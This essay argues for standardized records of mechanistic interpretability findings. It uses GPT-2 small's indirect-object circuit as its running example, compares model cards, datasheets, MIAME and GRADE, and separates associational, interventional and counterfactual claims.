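# Standardized Records of Interpretability Findings for Audit and Reuse

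## What an interpretability finding is and what a paper leaves out

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Developers design the procedure that trains a network but not the computation the network learns, so researchers have to work out that computation afterwards by looking inside. A *finding* is a claim about how components inside a model produce a behaviour, such as "these 26 parts of the model, in this arrangement, complete sentences of this kind". A *record* is a structured document that puts one finding's claim, evidence, limits and history in fixed places, so that others can check the finding or build on it. The field has no widely adopted format for records. Researchers write papers, and much of what a reader would want to know about a finding ends up outside the paper.

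Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say that a mechanistic analysis must examine the model's internals, beyond the relation of inputs to outputs, and must change something in those internals to establish cause and effect. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how researchers usually break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. If the test fails, they look for a better hypothesis or better parts.

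### Components, features and probes

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token position. Every layer reads these lists and adds to them. Each layer has two kinds of component. An attention head gives weights to the current and earlier positions and brings information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token's position a high weight. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at a single position. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. A component's *activations* are the numbers it produces while the model processes an input.

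GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. It is tiny by current standards, which makes it convenient to analyse. Researchers number the heads from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out some behaviour.

Heads and neurons are convenient units because they are built into the architecture. Sharkey and colleagues point out that they are often poor units of meaning, since one neuron or head may respond to several unrelated things. One response is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active units from a very large set. Each unit corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, called an SAE *feature*. A feature can appear to represent a concept but fail to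 fire on some instances of it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the method's pitfalls.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property chosen by the researcher, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a model's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the information can be decoded from the activations, but the probe alone can't show whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues consider a probe part of a mechanistic analysis only when researchers intervene on the direction it finds.

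### Three interventions

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences that stop just before a name. In the paper's example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), is a useful example for the three basic interventions.

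*Ablation* removes a component's contribution by putting another value in its place, and the choice of value matters. Zero can be a poor choice because later components may depend on the average value being there, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it. They instead used an average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names ("When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to"). No name repeats in those sentences. An average over the original sentences would still have carried the information that *some* name occurs twice, which is part of what the heads have to detect.

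*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the Mary-and-John sentence, $x_{\text{corr}}$ is a corrupted version with other names, and $F$ is a measure of how well the model does the task. In the form that Lan and colleagues give, the researcher runs the model on $x_{\text{corr}}$, overwrites the activation of component $k$ with its value from the clean run, and computes

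$$\Delta_F(k) = F\big(M^{(k)}_{\text{patched}}(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}})\big).$$

A large value is evidence that $k$ carries something needed for the task. One can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and look for a drop. Wang and colleagues did this with their own refinement, *path patching*, which holds the other heads fixed so that the patched activation travels only along direct routes from one head to a chosen target.

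*Steering* adds to or otherwise changes activations while the model runs, to push its output in some direction. It is the most practical of the three interventions but, on its own, the least informative about mechanism. Barez and colleagues stress that showing an intervention can change a behaviour establishes much less than showing exactly which mechanism produces that behaviour. Both kinds of result are called mechanistic interpretability, which is one reason to state exactly what a finding claims.

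### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. Their metric was the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. On a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The metric compares only the two names. The correct name's average probability among all the words the model could have produced was 49%.

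A model can solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit implements this procedure in three corresponding steps.

1. *Duplicate token heads* act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) act at the end of the sentence. They pick up that signal and turn the attention of the next group away from both occurrences of "John".
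3. *Name mover heads*, also at the end, attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output.

These are three of the circuit's seven classes, and they account for ten of its 26 heads. Four induction heads and two previous token heads form a second route for detecting the repetition. Two negative name movers push *against* the correct answer, and the researchers speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes. The researchers found the last eight heads, the backup name movers, by accident. They expected the behaviour to collapse when they ablated all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over the copying.

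The evidence for each class of head differs in kind and strength. To find the name movers, Wang and colleagues patched every head's direct path to the output and saw which patches hurt performance. They then tested the proposed function separately by computing what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. For all three heads, the name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. This strongly supports the claim that these heads copy names. For the duplicate token and induction heads, they had attention patterns and patching results, and they list further checks they skipped for lack of time.

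For the circuit as a whole they ablated every head outside it and measured the logit difference again. With $F(M)$ for the full model and $F(C)$ for the circuit,

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46,$$

which is 13% of 3.56. This is the source of the figure that people usually quote, that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. It is a measure of *faithfulness*, of how closely the circuit matches the full model on this metric.

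Two other results in the same paper make the 87% less impressive. Wang and colleagues also tested *completeness*, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after the same heads are knocked out of both. They did for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a greedy search for the worst case found sets where the two differed by as much as 3.09. That is also 87% of the original logit difference, but here a higher percentage is worse. In addition, a naive circuit half the size, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, so it would be the better circuit if judged on faithfulness alone. The 87% therefore supports the claim that the 26 heads are enough for most of the logit difference, under this kind of ablation and on these sentences, but not that the model uses no other heads. The circuit is also not the whole mechanism, because the researchers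 left the MLPs in place when they tested it. When they knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference dropped to −1.1 and the model favoured the wrong name.

### Auditing a finding and reusing it

An auditor of a finding like this (a reviewer, a regulator's contractor, or a company's own safety team) wants to know whether the evidence supports the claim. A later researcher or engineer wants to know whether the claim will hold in another model, on other text, or as part of a working tool.

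An auditor and an engineer can reach different conclusions about the same finding. The 87% figure could pass every check an auditor makes, and an engineer would still not know whether it holds for sentences outside the 15 templates. Someone who only needs name-copying heads can probably make good use of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, even though the circuit failed its hardest completeness test.

An auditor of the indirect-object circuit needs the exact wording of the claim, the metric, what replaced the ablated activations, how many sentences were used to compute each number, and every test that went badly. Lan and colleagues argue that peer review alone is not a sufficient check, and cite two reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of the same mechanism.

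The limits of a finding matter more for reuse. Wang and colleagues found that if an extra sentence repeats the correct name ("Mary had a good day"), GPT-2 small ranks the wrong name above the correct one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. They used their knowledge of the circuit to construct these sentences, so the result supports their account of it, but they also say that they do not fully understand what the heads do on them. Anyone who wanted to rely on the circuit in ordinary prose, where names often repeat, would need to know about both the higher error rate and this gap in understanding.

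Even a basic performance figure can be hard to compare across papers. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that the model ranks the correct name above the other name in 99.3% of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on a task with the same name, and treats roughly 80% as the expected level. Both figures can be right. Accuracy will be lower if the correct name has to beat every other token, not just the other name, and different prompts would also change it. But an engineer who sees the two numbers without their definitions cannot tell whether something has gone wrong.

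### Where the facts are now

Wang and colleagues were unusually thorough, and most of what either reader needs from the original study is public. It is spread widely, though.

| Fact | Who needs it | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Metric, type of ablation, the 87% figure | Auditor | Main text |
| Checks that the authors skipped | Auditor | Main text, after the results on the heads concerned |
| Number of sentence pairs per patching result (over 200) | Auditor | Appendix on path patching |
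| Effect-size cut-off for backup heads (2%) | Auditor | Appendix on backup heads |
| All 26 heads by layer and number | Both | Table in the appendix on minimality |
| The 15 templates | Both | Appendix on templates |
| Effect of removing the MLPs | Both | A sentence in the main text, figures in an appendix |
| First look at the larger GPT-2 medium, where some of the corresponding heads behave differently | Later user | Discussion section |
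| Code for the experiments | Both | Online repository |

The cut-off for backup heads is in an appendix, but it deserves more attention because the headline count of 26 heads depends on it. The authors call their choice of these eight heads arbitrary, though they add that the exact choice makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. The abstract on the conference's page for *Interpretability in the Wild* gives the circuit 28 heads, presumably a leftover from an earlier draft.

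The code has also aged. Wang and colleagues released it with the EasyTransformer library, since renamed TransformerLens. According to TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, some changes since the renaming break older code, and users with legacy code have to install the old version. This is a small obstacle for readers who know about it, but they won't learn about it from the paper, which still gives the old name.

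No version of the paper contains the later evidence about the circuit. Variengien, one of its authors, re-tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a method for measuring how well an explanation fits, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. This stricter test recovered about half of the logit difference, with a very wide spread. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than the faithfulness score had suggested, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. An auditor would want that judgement next to the 87%, but it is in a comment under a post on LessWrong, an internet forum. Other papers raise further doubts. For example, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that Wang and colleagues specified the circuit by its connections but tested it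 by ablating whole heads.

Facts needed for reuse are often recorded even further from the paper. One of the first things a later researcher would ask is whether other models do the task in the same way, and part of the answer is in the notes to a video, Nanda's *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*. According to the notes, GPT-Neo, an open model of similar design, does the task differently, while Stanford's Mistral models, which are versions of GPT-2 retrained from scratch, seem to resemble the original. Readers interested in unfinished work are invited to e-mail one of the authors, so their access to it depends on that author replying.

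Lan and colleagues think this pattern is general. Critiques, negative results and small replications are scattered across blog posts, Twitter threads, Discord servers and private correspondence, where newcomers cannot find them and a deletion can erase them. Lan and colleagues cite the LessWrong comment on the indirect-object circuit as one example. They argue from cases and do not measure how much evidence lies outside papers, so the size of the problem is uncertain. The indirect-object circuit is probably a mild case, because so many people have studied it and its authors discussed it publicly.

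General familiarity with a finding is also no substitute for a record of it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description of the circuit by GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. The description is right in outline, but it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and UC Berkeley, and it lists 5.8 and 6.9 as the standard induction heads. The two heads that passed the original paper's tests for induction are 5.5 and 6.9. The original paper calls 5.8 "fuzzy" because its attention weight is below 0.1 where a clear induction head would have a high one. An engineer who relied on GPT-5's list for an ablation experiment would unknowingly ablate 5.8 instead of 5.5.

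To spare both readers this search, a record needs fields for the claim and its assumptions, the exact model and components, the interventions and their results, the analysis choices, the scope, any predictions made in advance, later replications and failures, the data and code that still runs, and an overall grade for the evidence.

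## What model cards, datasheets and other reporting standards offer

Machine learning already has documentation standards for models, datasets and test results, and other sciences have older ones. None of them has a place for a causal claim about particular components inside a model, but several have fields worth copying into a record of interpretability findings. The history of these standards also shows how people behave when asked to fill in a form.

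### Model cards and datasheets

A model card is a one- or two-page document that a developer publishes with a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed nine sections in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are conditions that might affect the model's performance, such as the age of the people in a photograph, the camera or the lighting. The quantitative analyses give results separately for each factor and for combinations of factors, because a good average can hide poor performance on a particular group. In the example card for a smile detector, "smiling" verdicts are wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

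Two of these fields would carry over to a record almost unchanged. Under intended use, developers list out-of-scope uses, for example "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". Under factors, they list the factors they expect to matter and, separately, the ones they tested, and explain any difference between the lists. For the indirect-object circuit, one relevant factor is whether the correct name appears more than once. The record would give separate error rates for prompts with and without the repetition.

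A model card describes a whole model, and its evidence is how well the model's outputs match the correct answers. Mitchell and colleagues mention interpretability methods only among the card's optional details. A developer could add a circuit diagram, but the card has no field for the intervention used to produce it or for the values that replaced the ablated activations.

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the datasheet from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with one listing its operating characteristics and test results. Their questions fall into seven groups that follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The collection questions cover where the data came from, how and when people gathered it, and whether anyone validated it.

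The datasheet questions about maintenance are probably the most useful for interpretability. They cover who looks after the dataset, whether it has an erratum, what happens to older versions, and whether others can add to it and have their additions checked. A paper has no such section, which is partly why Variengien's re-test of the indirect-object circuit ended up in a forum comment. Gebru and colleagues say they do not intend datasheets for version tracking, for tracing provenance in the technical sense, or as proof that a dataset measures what its creators think it measures.

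When Gebru and colleagues tested a draft of their questions with product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions if they were grouped in one section. Gebru and colleagues removed the section and spread its questions over the relevant stages of the work. People filling in an interpretability record might well avoid the awkward questions too if they were all kept for a final "limitations" box.

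### Forms for explanations and evaluations

Some later forms come closer to interpretability. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) introduces a form for methods that explain a model's predictions. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) introduces one for the metrics that researchers use to score such explanations (XAI is short for explainable AI). The similarly named *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces cards for models' scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do.

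| Form | One form describes | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability Fact Sheet | An explanation method | **Functional:** supervision level, problem type, target, breadth, computational cost, applicable models, relation to the model, feature types, assumptions. **Operational:** explanation family, medium, interaction, domain, transparency, audience, function, causal or not, trust against performance, provenance. **Usability:** soundness, completeness, context, interactiveness, actionability, chronology, coherence, novelty, complexity, personalisation, parsimony. **Safety:** information leakage, misuse, invariance, quality. **Validation:** user studies, synthetic experiments |
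| XAI Evaluation Card | A metric for explanations | **Identity:** name, target property, grounding level. **Scope:** evaluation context, assumptions. **Validation:** implementation, validation evidence, gaming risk, known failure cases. **Relationships:** related metrics, handling of disagreements, limitations |
| Evaluation Card | Benchmark results | **Design:** goals, validity, preregistration. **Before execution:** protocol, scoring, data splits, pilots, contamination. **Execution:** run logs, adaptations, analysis. **Lifecycle:** data access, maintenance. **Reporting:** transparency, replication |

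The fact sheet comes closest to having a causal field. Sokol and Flach observe that most explanations are not causal and want a method's designers to tell users so. An explanation might correctly tell a loan applicant which change would reverse the model's decision without showing what makes people repay loans. This field describes a whole method, but a record of a finding also has to name the component, the output it affects and the intervention that showed the effect. Their "invariance" field covers whether a method gives the same explanation when rerun, and whether explanations stay comparable across training runs of the same model. An engineer who wants to use a circuit in a retrained model needs to know the second.

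Gipiškis and Kurasova include a filled-in card for deletion AUC, a metric that removes the features an explanation ranks as most important, step by step, and measures the area under the curve of the model's confidence. The method is closely related to ablation, and the card lists problems that ablation shares. The result depends heavily on what replaces the removed features. Removal can produce an input so unnatural that this, rather than the loss of the features, lowers the model's confidence. And if two features carry the same information, the model can use the one that remains, much as the backup name movers took over in GPT-2 small.

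The "gaming risk" field describes how a method could score well without producing better explanations. Faithfulness scores need a similar field, as the high score of the naive indirect-object circuit shows.

In the same example, Gipiškis and Kurasova treat a high deletion AUC as a success, which looks like a mistake. Researchers usually define the metric as the area under the curve of the model's confidence, so a good explanation, which makes confidence fall quickly, gives a *small* area. None of the twelve fields is for the formula or for whether higher or lower is better, so an author can complete every field and still give the reader the wrong idea of what a good score is.

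Reuel and colleagues deal with this kind of ambiguity by giving every score a full path. For the claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", the path specifies that the score is accuracy on the advanced-math part of a benchmark called MATH-500, within a collection published by the company Artificial Analysis. Such a path would also have cleared up the conflict between the two accuracy figures for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They also display each record in two ways. Researchers see a list of the missing settings, while policy staff see a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." An auditor and an engineer could likewise share one record of an interpretability finding, each with a display suited to their work.

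### MIAME and GRADE

Lan and colleagues cite two standards from outside computing as precedents for interpretability. MIAME, from biology, sets out what researchers must report about an experiment. GRADE, from medicine, is a procedure for judging how far to trust a body of evidence.

A microarray is a small surface covered with thousands of spots of DNA. Researchers wash a labelled sample over it, and the brightness of each spot indicates how active the corresponding gene was. Around 2000 this was producing huge amounts of data that hardly anyone outside the original laboratory could use. Laboratories measured in different units and usually published only final ratios, with nothing to show how reliable each one was. In response, Brazma, Hingamp and colleagues (2001), in *Minimum information about a microarray experiment (MIAME)*, listed what others would need in order to interpret an experiment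 and verify its results. The list has six parts:

1. the experimental design, including which sample went on which array
2. the design of each array, down to the individual spots
3. the samples and how the laboratory prepared them
4. the conditions under which the samples bound to the arrays
5. the measurements
6. the controls and methods used to make different arrays comparable

For the measurements, Brazma and colleagues wanted data at three levels: the scanned images, the numbers that software extracted from each image, and the final table of gene activity. They also wanted a description of every calculation between these levels. The equivalent for a circuit would be the result for each sentence, the averages over sentences, and the headline figure, but papers on circuits usually print only the last two.

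The MIAME working group agreed on everything except whether to require the images. The images took up a lot of disk space, and a considerable minority opposed requiring them. The FGED Society, the body behind MIAME, later published a short list of critical elements. The list still starts with raw data, but its example file types hold intensities already extracted from the images. Interpretability researchers would face a similar choice about activations, which can take up far more space than the model they came from.

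Brazma and colleagues made two other decisions that suit a young field. They specified content and left the technical format to others. They also refused to prescribe any platform, software or method of analysis, since microarray technology was changing too fast, and required only enough detail for a reader to see how the researchers reached their conclusions. Where no standard vocabulary existed, authors could define their own terms in triplets of qualifier, value and source (cell type; epithelial; *Gray's Anatomy*, 38th edition). An interpretability record could define "ablation" the same way, with "type of ablation" as the qualifier, "average over sentences with three unrelated names" as the value, and the paper that defines it as the source.

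GRADE applies after the reporting stage that MIAME covers. Reviewers take one outcome, such as deaths within a year of a treatment, gather the studies that bear on it, and rate their certainty in the combined evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies are at risk of bias, disagree with each other, are imprecise, or address the question only indirectly, or if less favourable results seem to have gone unpublished. They can raise it, mostly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. They give a reason for each change.

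The ratings still depend on judgement, and two panels can rate the same studies differently, but a reader can see at which step they disagreed. Indirectness is probably the most relevant of these criteria for interpretability, where researchers often use evidence from a small model to support a claim about a large one. Researchers could build similar tiers for mechanistic claims, although the field has no obvious counterpart to the randomised trial to start from.

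### Whether people follow the standards

The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), uses fairly old data, from October 2022. It covers all 74,970 model repositories then on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Of these, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so the models people used mostly came with some documentation.

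Coverage of the different sections was much less even. Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect each section and found that 74.3% of cards described training, but only 17.4% had a section on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section. The share of cards with these two sections was also falling over time. Developers were far more likely to describe what they had done than where it fails, and there is little reason to expect interpretability researchers to behave differently.

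More recent figures for evaluation results are worse. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For ordinary benchmarks, they checked only two settings needed to rerun a test, the temperature (which controls how random the model's choice of words is) and the maximum output length. They checked a few more for tests of AI agents. At least one of these settings was missing in 96.5% of cases. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers gave none of the basic settings and the outside parties gave 16.6% of them.

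Reuel and colleagues also measured how much of their 28-field schema they could fill for each benchmark, and the median was 10.7%. They took most of the benchmark descriptions from automatically generated cards, which existed for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Some fields may therefore be blank because their software had not collected the information, which may be in the benchmark's own paper, where an auditor would still have to find it.

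MIAME had stronger backing than any of these forms. According to *GEO and MIAME*, from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), many journals and funders require microarray data to comply with MIAME. The submission procedure for GEO, NCBI's large public repository, follows the MIAME checklist, so researchers who supply everything requested comply automatically. This backing has kept the standard in use after the FGED Society closed.

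Even so, when Ioannidis and colleagues (2009) had two teams of analysts independently try to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 *Nature Genetics* articles, most attempts failed. The articles were published in 2005 and 2006, several years after MIAME. As *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses* reports, the teams reproduced two results in principle and six partially or with discrepancies, but could not reproduce the other ten.

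The main reason for failure was unavailable data. Most discrepancies came from incomplete descriptions of the data or of the processing. Since MIAME covers all of these, the result is stronger evidence against how journals enforced the standard than against its choice of fields. The study can't show whether MIAME helped, because Ioannidis and colleagues had no earlier articles for comparison and examined only 18 articles from one journal.

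There is little direct evidence that documentation helps anyone. Liang and colleagues came closest to running an experiment. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the researchers compared downloads before and after with those of 92 similar models. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in that batch. Downloads measure how attractive a model is, but a good card should sometimes persuade people *not* to use one. The most useful finding may be that each card took an average of 40 minutes to write.

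### Box-ticking and visible gaps

The usual objection to such forms is that people learn to fill them in without thinking, and readers then trust the result too much. Lan and colleagues, who want guidelines for interpretability, also warn that when a study passes a checklist, it can create a false sense of rigour. Mitchell and colleagues concede that the quality of a model card depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and doubt that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones.

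In a mild example from the Hugging Face data, only 2% of cards had a section on environmental impact, and model-building software had written about 85% of those sections from a template. Some of the information may well be useful, since the software tracks carbon emissions, but the developer did not have to think about it. Gebru and colleagues oppose automatic datasheets because they want the questions to make people reflect early enough to change what they do. Reuel and colleagues, by contrast, collect what they can by software and leave the rest blank, arguing that developers have rarely adopted forms that need filling in by hand. Gipiškis and Kurasova propose that a language model draft factual fields, such as the link to the code, and that the author write the ones that need judgement, such as gaming risk. That seems the most sensible arrangement for findings too. Software can log the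 model version and the number of prompts, but the author should judge how strong a claim the evidence supports.

Lan and colleagues answer the objection by keeping requirements minimal and leaving researchers free in everything else. Reuel and colleagues go further, with no pass mark and no grades. A developer who leaves something out faces no penalty except that readers can see the gap. This answers much of the objection, because a blank field is informative even if its author is careless or dishonest. Reuel and colleagues could calculate the 96.5% only because their schema has a fixed place for the temperature.

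But it works only for specific fields. One vague sentence is enough to fill a box labelled "limitations", and a keyword search like the one Liang and colleagues used would count it as complete. Researchers would find it harder to be vague about what replaced the ablated activations, or whether they tried any sentences from outside their templates. A blank can also mean that the researchers did not run a test, that they ran it and left out the result, or that the test made no sense for this finding. Gipiškis and Kurasova let authors mark a field as not applicable if they briefly justify it. A record should also accept "not tested". Wang and colleagues were open about the checks they had skipped, and a form that treated this as a failure would encourage the next team not to report theirs.

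Nobody has yet shown that developers fill in more fields once readers can see the empty ones. Reuel and colleagues have so far only interviewed potential users, who were mostly positive. The microarray articles passed review at a leading journal with data missing, so someone, whether reviewers, repository staff or customers, has to be willing to send incomplete records back.

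## Stating the claim, its strength and its assumptions

The claim is the first field in a record, and the one where ordinary scientific prose causes the most trouble. Researchers write that a layer "encodes" refusal, that heads "perform" a task, or that a feature "controls" honesty. Depending on the paper, such a sentence can mean a correlation, an experimental result, or a full account of how the model works. Both an auditor and an engineer who plans to use the feature as a control need to know which is meant.

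### Three levels of causal question

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into Judea Pearl's three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Its running example is refusal, when a chat model declines a harmful request. Let $h$ be the activations at one layer, and let $y = 1$ if the model refuses and $y = 0$ if it complies.

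At the level of association, the researcher only observes the model and asks whether the activations help to predict refusal:

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y).$$

A probe can test whether a layer's activations predict refusal. But the activations could predict refusal without helping to cause it. An earlier layer might detect something, such as violent vocabulary, that affects both these activations and whether the model refuses.

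At the level of intervention, the researcher overwrites the activations with chosen values $\tilde{h}$, an operation that Pearl writes as "do", and compares

$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h})) \quad \text{with} \quad p(y).$$

In patching, ablation and steering, the researcher sets the activations directly, so if refusal changes, violent vocabulary in the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

A counterfactual question is about a single event. For example, after a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals) has succeeded, a researcher might ask which change to the activations would have made the model refuse *that* prompt. If the prompt is $x_0$, the researcher wants replacement activations $\tilde{h}$ for which $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0) = 1$.

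| Level | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
| Intervention | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the intervention will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On this run, the change would have caused refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

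Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues are especially strict about counterfactual claims, which sit at the top level. In Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals, a researcher first infers from the observed run all the background factors that produced it, then makes the change, then recomputes the outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching performs only the second step, and that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are interventional claims in counterfactual wording.

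This is probably too strict for claims about a single activation. Apart from the random choice of words at the end, a transformer does the same computation every time it processes the same prompt, so a researcher who reruns the prompt with one activation replaced has arguably held the background fixed already. The problem is worse for claims about concepts, since nobody knows exactly which activations would have differed if the model had been "less honest". Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers. A record can avoid most of this dispute by stating whether a result is an average over many prompts or applies to one particular prompt. Someone investigating a specific incident needs a result for that particular prompt, because an average can hide prompts on which the intervention had the opposite effect.

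### The estimand and the explanations left open

Joshi and colleagues use two terms from statistics and causal inference to specify what researchers measured, which the level of a claim doesn't settle. One is the *estimand*, the exact quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it without error. For a probe, it might be a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting "singular or plural" from the activations at layer 8. For patching, it might be the average change in logit difference over a given set of sentences. Researchers can agree that a head "matters" for a task but use different estimands.

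An *equivalence class* is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. Joshi and colleagues compare it to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, a probe's accuracy cannot show whether a model uses a property or merely carries it as a by-product, but an intervention can.

For example, faithfulness alone does not distinguish the 26-head indirect-object circuit from the naive circuit half its size, since both come close to the full model. Wang and colleagues separated them by knocking out random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. Under these knockouts, the naive circuit diverged much further from the full model than the 26-head circuit did. Their greedy search for worst-case knockouts did not separate the two, because both did about equally badly.

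With sparse autoencoders, the ambiguity comes from the mathematics. An autoencoder consists of an encoder $r$, which turns activations $x$ into units, and a decoder $q$, which turns the units back into activations. Take any invertible function $a$ that mixes the units. Then

$$(q \circ a)\big((a^{-1} \circ r)(x)\big) = q(r(x)),$$

so the mixed version reconstructs the activations exactly as well. Reconstruction alone can't determine whether one unit stands for speech and another for music, or whether each stands for a blend of the two. SAE training also rewards solutions with few active units, which rules out many of these mixtures, but Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse solutions can still score about equally well.

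Labels add another ambiguity. A researcher might call a feature "honesty" because it separates a set of honest statements from a set of dishonest ones. If the honest statements were also more formal, "formality" would fit the data just as well. The record should therefore identify the texts the researcher contrasted, along with the label.

How much mixing matters depends on how the finding will be used. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier can tolerate a lot of mixing, as long as a straight boundary still separates the two groups of examples. Steering requires at least the right group of directions for the concept, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual direction. If the record states the equivalence class, an engineer can judge whether the finding is precise enough for the job.

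### How researchers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers to find out how often wording goes beyond evidence. Each claim received one grade for its method and one for its language. For methods, probing counts as association, patching as intervention, and causal scrubbing as counterfactual, the top level. For language, "correlates with" counts as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "performs" and "the circuit" as counterfactual.

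The wording was stronger than the method in 53.5% of the 185 claims with valid grades (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). In 76 cases it was one level too strong, typically because a paper reported patching some components and then referred to "the circuit". In 23 cases it was two levels too strong, for example when a paper described a probing result as "the model encodes X". The rate was similar in abstracts (53.3%) and elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the overstatement.

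The figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. "The circuit" may mean "the circuit we found", and when Joshi and colleagues recoded the 12 claims that depended only on such conventions, the rate fell to 47.0%. They also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, did the original coding under human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then graded the same claims from a fixed prompt. Their agreement on wording was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), just below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance for substantial agreement. The share of claims graded too strong ranged from 34% to 66% across the models, and was 41.9% in the second run of Opus 4.5. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which reflects only the choice of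 papers, and the papers were not chosen at random.

Joshi and colleagues say that nobody should cite the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy, because it measures what a reader could take from the wording. One of the papers they used to calibrate the coding is worded too strongly by their standard, even though several groups have independently replicated its findings.

They also offer authors a checklist of seven items:

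1. What am I measuring (the estimand)?
2. At which level does my method provide evidence?
3. Which level does my claim require?
4. Is the method's level at least as high as the claim's? If not, add experiments or weaken the claim.
5. Which alternatives have I not ruled out?
6. What did I vary to test robustness (for example prompt templates, random seeds or types of ablation)?
7. What does the claim apply to, and where does it stop?

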